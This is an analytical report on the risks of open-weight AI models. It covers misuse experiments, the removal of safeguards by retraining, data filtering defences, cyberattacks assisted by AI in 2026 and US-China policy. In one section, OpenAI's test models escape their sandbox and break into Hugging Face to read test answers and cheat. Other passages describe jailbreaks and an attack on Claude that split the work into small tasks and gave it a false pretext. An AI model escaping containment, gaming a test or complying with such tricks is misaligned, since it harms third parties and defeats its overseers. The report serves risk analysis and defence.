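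The organisational work of adopting a model is harder to measure. Someone has to connect the model to old databases, get security approval, train staff and find out when its answers are wrong. If DoorDash, a technology company, would need six months to replace one embedded model, a defence ministry could easily take years to introduce one. The Chinese army's tenders are also evidence that adoption takes work, since it was advertising for contractors to install models that anyone can download free.

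## Controlled tests of misuse

An army can hire contractors to make a downloaded model useful, but a lone criminal or a small terrorist group must rely on what the model can do by itself. Researchers have run experiments to measure how much a model helps, mostly with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 results on open models were fairly reassuring, but the cyber results from late 2026 are less so. The best evidence on biology comes from closed models.

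### How an experiment measures marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, whose argument Commey builds on, argue that marginal risk is the right way to judge an open model. Measuring the added harm directly would require letting volunteers attack real targets, so researchers measure uplift instead, meaning how much better people do at a harmless stand-in task with the model than with some alternative. Some experiments compare models with one another without human participants, which is quicker but assumes that a user could act on whatever the model produces.

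The measured uplift from a new model depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that novices complete a laboratory task 5% of the time with a search engine, 20% with an existing open model and 23% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 over the existing model. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish the new model. But if ten releases in a row each add 3 points, the success rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though each developer can truthfully say that its release changed little.

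An open model can perform much worse than a closed model tested with its safeguards switched off and still be the most helpful tool a criminal can obtain.

Even a well-chosen comparison tests tasks that are much easier than an attack. Many biology tests are multiple-choice, and simulated computer networks usually have nobody defending them. A real attacker also has to obtain materials or access, get every step right and avoid detection. If the testers tried hard to raise the score, a low score is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

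### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A rigorous misuse test of an open model involves changing its weights, as a determined attacker would. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing kinds of safeguards. Even training on harmless text can erode them, and Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users may do this without noticing.

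OpenAI tested how its two gpt-oss models could be misused before it published them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

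One of the biology tests covered the stages of creating a biological threat. The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the version planned for release would have revealed almost nothing about what an attacker could do with it.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed o3 model, whose refusals they had also removed. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser.

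Extra training on 264 practice hacking challenges raised the model's score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level set. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

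OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both, since on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored about as well.

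OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and its own staff ran most of the tests. The comparisons also had two flaws with opposite effects. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss and left the rival open models as they were, which exaggerates what gpt-oss added. They also used an unrestricted o3 to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted version. Most criminals could not get that much, so this comparison understates what gpt-oss added. On balance, the conclusion that the release added little in 2025 seems sound.

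This conclusion applied to one model at one time. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could make open models dangerous, and recommended weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They attributed the hacking failures to the model's difficulty with long tasks, and there was reason to expect this to change because developers were working to make models better at them.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a screen

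By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on questions about failed experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). This result did not show that a beginner could use o3's advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, often holds back untrained people in biology.

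*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks represented the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

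Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. More people in the AI group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, when each step is compared separately. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one because only nine people finished the main sequence.

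The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI found it less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

AI made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat human experts without AI on three of the four task sets the experts had attempted. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

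The ratio alone leaves the size of the effect unclear, since accuracy 4.16 times as high could mean a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, expectations alone probably do not explain an effect this large.

The two trials are compatible if AI helps more with finding and applying information than with handling cells and equipment. But both used models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. The sequence errors that held back the novices in the laboratory trial may therefore be less common now, and automated equipment could replace some of the manual skill.

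Neither trial tested an open-weight model, so neither measured what an open release adds, but both are still informative about open models. In the laboratory trial, the AI companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so participants had something close to an open model with its safeguards removed. Open models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests, so people can probably now download something at least as useful as what these novices had.

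In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. This suggests that an open release added little risk at the time, since a downloaded copy is not much more dangerous if hosted models give the same information. If closed developers strengthened their safeguards, the open model would become the easier source and its release would add more risk.

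### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested what Chinese open models can do and how readily they refuse dangerous requests. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals), compared with 8% for American models. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only abilities and cost. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, the same share as GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that anyone could buy.

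CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a known software flaw without stating a purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI notes that users can remove refusals from any open model, so these tests show only the minimum help people could get from the model.

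Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks that AISI set it in December, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the success rates for two simulated company networks and puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

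| Open model | Test | Open model's result | Closed models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated) | GPT-5.4 mini 32%, GPT-5.5 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | The same puzzles | 39% | Mythos Preview 66%, GPT-5.5 71% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, complete attack | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Small company network | 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5, 2 of 10 |
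| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Harder version of that network | 1 success | Mythos 5, none |

The difference between three successes and two could easily be chance. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the results do not necessarily mean either model could break into a well-defended network. K3.1 Pro also trails the newest closed models. It could not complete the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did.

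K3.1 Pro may have added little for a major intelligence agency, but its release gave criminals a level of hacking ability that had been very hard to get. They could not use Mythos 5, and they could buy other strong closed models only with cyber safeguards on. AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level, so Moonshot could not have argued that other open models were about as capable at hacking, as OpenAI could in 2025 about gpt-oss and biology.

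Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up sometime in 2027 with the best closed models of late 2026, according to Martin. If so, defenders have some months to prepare for capabilities they can already see in closed models.

### Protections that might survive release

Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where a little retraining can recover it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the knowledge out by filtering the training text for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the stricter version, they discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

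They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text. These models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology but about as well on other subjects. The researchers next tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million fragments of relevant text. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier protections had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

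The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An attacker could do the same by connecting a model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search engine could simply read the passage. This reply is good for isolated facts but weaker when the user needs a model to combine many technical papers and apply them to a particular problem.

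A method called circuit breaking partly closes this gap. It alters a trained model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, making it hard for the model to use a passage even when the passage contains the answer. By itself, it fails quickly once someone retrains the model, even on harmless text. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

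Retraining for 10,000 steps is also inexpensive. Each run took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. Good training material is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of fairly harmless papers, which cost over $200,000 to create along with its test questions. They think a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. That would be a serious obstacle for a lone attacker but a minor one for a government, which could use its own specialists and classified research. Filtering therefore does little against a state that secretly retrains an open model.

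The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work in a leading model. Filtering out only part of the material may do very little. OpenAI removed about half of certain biology material from gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an otherwise similar model trained without that filtering.

Filtering is probably less useful against hacking. It works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, whereas hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have. Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking data had a limited effect, which is consistent with this. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering can stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because these behaviours need no specialised knowledge.

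Other methods have done worse. Some researchers simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them, but in outside tests, a leading version resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Özcan and colleagues mention a proposal, which they describe as early-stage, to encrypt the weights so that only people with a key can modify the model.

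### Tying release to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should release each model only as openly as they can show is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could work with it on a protected system without getting the weights. Government institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds and tests, with advice from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

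The obvious objection is that one careless developer can defeat the scheme. Özcan and colleagues themselves give an example. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index, but that index does not measure danger.

Judging releases only by marginal risk makes this worse. Once a careless developer has published a dangerous model, the next comparable release adds almost no risk, so even a careful developer can justify it. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. A fixed limit on absolute danger would prevent this, but developers that respected it would sometimes have to withhold a model when people could already download an equivalent one. Withholding it would lose them customers and prevent little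 harm.

In reply, Özcan and colleagues call for safety institutes in different countries to develop common standards. This is more realistic for AI than it was for cryptography, because very few developers can train a model near the frontier. An agreement that included Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba would cover most of the strongest open models. Restraint by only some developers also has some value, because it gives defenders time to prepare before the careless developer catches up.

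But the Chinese companies whose models have refused so few of the testers' requests are the developers that most need to agree, and they would need a reason to accept the standards. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests that the US government could write safety standards for every model, open or closed, American or foreign. It argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing on present evidence. CAISI's parent agency already has the authority to issue such standards, though not to make them binding. A bank might refuse to use a model that failed, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to improve, but criminals would have no reason to avoid that model.

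## Recorded attacks and defence

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and many of the attackers used cheap, open-weight Chinese models. Others used closed models, sometimes with stolen access. For most attacks, nobody has publicly established which model the attackers used.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. It blamed free attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to hosted models, which may be closed. Martin gives no figures for how often attackers used each route.

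An operator gives this software a goal, and it splits the goal into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and picks the next move, often against many targets at once. The most prominent example is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026, ostensibly for testing an organisation's own defences. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. As Cox (2026) explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, users connect whichever model they prefer, from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another developer. In a demonstration by a Tokyo security company, ARTEX needed three lines of instructions and about three minutes to retrieve email addresses and passwords.

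The engineer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but this made little difference. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some panels belong to researchers and professional testers.

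The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So far, the attacks have also been noisy enough to detect easily.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 2,094 from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. But one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports. In October, a break-in at one contractor may have exposed staff data from at least six police forces.

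*Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have helped in many of the Japanese cases, and names no model. A Japanese security firm found signs of ARTEX in some attacks, and researchers think it may have been used in attacks on about 80 companies (News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*). Even if all 80 reported a breach in early October, they would make up less than a tenth of that month's reports. Knowing that an attacker used ARTEX also doesn't establish which model was behind it.

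On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI tools against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It gave no count of incidents, and Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the groups responsible or announce any arrests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

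The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and advised organisations to let software automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The best public information about the models comes from an earlier FBI alert.

### Open and closed models in real attacks

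That alert, from 13 November, drew on an analysis of attacker-controlled ARTEX installations. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and failure to refuse when the user described the work as security testing, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

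This is the strongest evidence linking open models to the autumn attacks, but it does not show that publishing the weights caused them. DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models through its own service, and the attackers may have paid for that. If so, DeepSeek could have closed their accounts, but the published weights would have let them move to another host or a private machine.

Attackers have also used closed models. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful. Just Security reports that they got round the safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks and telling Claude that it was fixing security flaws. Claude did roughly 80 to 90% of the work. Greig also reports that Amazon discovered a group that stole credentials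 for AI models and used the stolen access to search for more credentials.

| Attack | Reported scale | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Claude (closed) |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | One company breached, and four accounts on other services | OpenAI models (closed) |
| ConnectWise, an American software supplier, autumn 2026 | Attempts to sign in to over 2,250 customers' cloud systems | Unidentified, through ARTEX |
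| Vapor Panda, a group based in China, October 2026 | Over 200 targets, malware planted at nine | Unidentified, through ARTEX |
| ARTEX installations in the FBI's analysis | No count given | Mostly Chinese, especially DeepSeek Flash |

The attackers in the FBI's analysis mostly chose a cheap model over the most capable open one. The rise in attacks began in September, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open model to match Mythos 5 in the British government's hacking tests. The Center for AI Safety concludes from the use of DeepSeek that models behind the frontier can significantly raise the threat. This complicates the case for openness, because open models can help criminals long before they are good enough to make a state's secret lead worthless.

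### The Hugging Face intrusion

One of the best-documented attacks by AI agents started by accident in a closed developer's laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it applies to customers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

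The test machines had no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an intermediary program. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, used it to break out, and moved across OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers.

The models uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that ran their commands when the company's servers processed it. They then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend, until they reached the production database and read the answers. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and relayed their traffic through one of them. OpenAI thinks they did this to cheat on the test.

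Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system detected the intrusion. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the company's staff first gave it to leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model itself kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house.

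When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack by the time the two companies spoke. Hugging Face found that the models had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

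### Open models as a defence

Advocates of open models like this case because, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out, the attacking models had no safeguards, while safeguards blocked the defenders. The case also fits the argument in July's industry letter that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded more broadly that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hosting open models is the company's business, so he had a commercial interest in saying so.

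The case shows that a defender can need a model it controls, and that an open model some months behind the frontier can be good enough for urgent work. It is much weaker evidence that defenders in general need open weights. A closed developer can approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Even with prior approval, Hugging Face would have had to send the log to an outside company, and a victim without approval might have had to wait. But few victims have Hugging Face's computers or its expertise with open models, so most would probably find it easier to use a hosted model with prior approval.

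Nobody knows how much worse the intrusion would have been without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, and its staff could have read the log more slowly or asked the developer of a closed model for an exemption. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The intrusion also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent accidents. That same summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But OpenAI could deactivate its prototype, encrypt it and cut off its own researchers' access, which no developer can do with a published model.

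The public learned of a powerful unreleased prototype only because it attacked a company that disclosed the break-in. If a government's secret model did the same, the government would have strong reasons to stay silent, and the victim might blame a rival state.

### What the incident reports leave out

OpenAI could confirm its part in the intrusion from its own records, but no developer has records of a model that an attacker runs privately. Investigators can often identify the attack software, and sometimes the group behind it, without learning which model made the decisions. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state even though it used ARTEX, which anyone could download. Criminals and spies will probably get harder to tell apart as they come to use the same tools.

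The best-documented misuse cases tend to involve closed models, because their developers can monitor how their services are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may use open ones to avoid monitoring. The FBI's analysis of ARTEX has a different weakness, because the installations investigators can examine may be those of careless attackers.

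Victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The FBI reported that investment scams cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025. It could link $632 million of that, or about 7%, to AI, and says the AI-related losses may be understated. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* takes the small share as a sign that most victims fail to recognise AI, but it could also mean that most of the scammers did not use it.

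Reports also lag behind events. In early November, when the NCSC published its annual review, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements cover slightly different things, but anyone who judged the danger in October from published reports would have underestimated it.

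The biggest gap in the evidence is what would have happened that autumn without the open models. ARTEX appeared around the time open models were improving quickly, and it might have caused a wave of attacks by itself. Without DeepSeek's weights, some attackers would have used stolen access to closed models, and others would have given up. The additional harm from publishing the weights depends on how many would have given up, which no incident report records. It would help to know what share of attackers run models on machines they control rather than through a developer's service, because withholding weights affects the first group far more.

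Incident data probably understate the benefits of open models as well as the harm, because a company that uses an open model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it has no breach to report.

### Biological attacks and other mass-casualty harm

The harm reported that autumn was mainly stolen data, stolen credentials and interrupted services. There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI model, open or closed, giving meaningful help to a biological attacker. The nearest recorded cases involve explosives. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT, a closed service, to help plan the attack.

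The absence of a biological attack is some evidence that capable models do not quickly make such attacks common. Hackers adopted AI tools within months, but nothing comparable has happened in biology. This is consistent with the laboratory trial in which AI did not significantly help novices complete the main steps of making a virus. Few people want to cause mass death, and those who do still need materials and practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

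But a short period without an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If open models created a 10% chance of a biological attack each year, there would still be an 81% chance of seeing none in two years. Open models as good as the closed ones in that laboratory trial have been available for less than two years, and an attacker who started with one might still be preparing. Failed attempts may also go unnoticed, and police may keep a foiled plot secret. Even a 10% annual risk could outweigh the harm from all the data stolen in the autumn of 2026, because a successful attack might kill thousands.

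## How Washington and Beijing have responded

Governments might accept some of the risk from open models if those models made the great powers less dangerous to one another. Any such effect should show in how the United States and China have behaved since January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model that surprised officials and investors by coming close to the best American ones. Both governments have since promoted open models to gain an advantage, but they have also moved towards tighter controls as the models improved, and neither has visibly become less secretive.

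| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A US commission recommends a state programme to build AGI |
| January 2025 | A US rule restricts exports of the most advanced closed weights and exempts open ones. DeepSeek publishes R1 days later |
| July 2025 | The US AI Action Plan backs American open models |
| November 2025 | The United States launches the Genesis Mission, a public programme of AI for science |
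| June 2026 | The United States requires export licences for two hosted Claude models |
| July 2026 | Chinese officials reportedly discuss curbs on releases. Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, and Xi Jinping endorses both open source and control |
| 4 October 2026 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two House committee chairs propose keeping Chinese models out of federal systems |

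### American policy from the Manhattan proposal to Kimi K3

The most prominent call for a state programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Two months before R1, it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government would have signed multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would have given the project its highest priority for scarce supplies. Congress has not publicly funded it. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump's executive order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can apply AI to them. The mission is public and mostly about science, but some of the work may be secret because the same department runs the nuclear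 weapons laboratories.

American officials had already considered how open weights would affect great-power rivalry and expected them to worsen it. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warned in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 study, that foreign armed forces could build on open models. It thought this could speed up a global competition in military AI and undercut American controls on chip exports. It still advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them.

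In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that came close to the reasoning behind the case for openness. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each improvement in open models would therefore have freed some closed models from control, because there was no point in restricting a model when anyone could download a more powerful one. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

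R1's release cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Six months later, his administration's AI Action Plan instructed agencies to support American open models, on the grounds that they could become world standards in business and research. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that the plan's subtitle is "Winning the Race". The Biden administration had treated AI as a race that a country could lead but might never finish, whereas the Trump administration thinks the race can be won. The plan also called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the administration evidently saw no conflict between supporting open models and running secret ones.

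Kimi K3 put this policy under strain in July 2026. Within a day of its release, it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched ranking for coding web pages, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). US officials began considering restrictions on Chinese models. China Daily, the Chinese state newspaper, complained in *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) that some policymakers had proposed compulsory "kill switches" that would let the US government shut a model down remotely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the concerns and told Axios that excellent open models "should be used", according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). The dispute was over whether Chinese models helped or hurt American companies and security, and hardly anyone in it suggested that K3 gave the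 United States a reason to compete less.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, about a week after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Clayton's appointment suggests that the White House sees advanced AI mainly as a security matter, and he would be a natural person to oversee a secret programme. On the public evidence, however, the force is a policy task force. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which a group planning to build a model in secret would have little reason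 to do. The force's existence is almost no evidence of whether a secret programme exists elsewhere.

### Why Beijing allowed open releases

Chinese motives for openness have been competitive too. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, list three reasons: prestige and influence, a wish to undermine American AI companies' revenue, and training costs low enough to make free models affordable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds a shortage of chips, which makes it hard for a Chinese company to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on their own chips. If Webster is right, American chip controls have encouraged Chinese openness, and Chinese companies might publish less if they had plenty of chips.

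The Chinese authorities have guarded the knowledge behind AI models even when the weights are public. Soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

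According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported on 8 July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options reportedly went as far as barring public release. Nine days later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

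Webster thinks that observers who took this as a decision in favour of open weights misread it. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the speech closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. Webster infers only that Beijing had found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since it could have stopped any of them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because China already identifies and monitors people online thoroughly. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to Webster more likely to change it.

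### The October draft

The controls that Beijing proposed two months later fit Webster's guess. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The banned items include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find software flaws. The ministry says it fears attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

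The draft treats different ways of taking a model abroad very differently.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
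| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on other machines abroad | Needs a licence |
| Exports the core technology of a model trained on the state's key sensitive data, or of an agent built for defence | Banned |

The last row comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It almost exactly matches the objection that a state can make secret additions to an open model. China can release the base model worldwide while keeping whatever the state adds from its own data.

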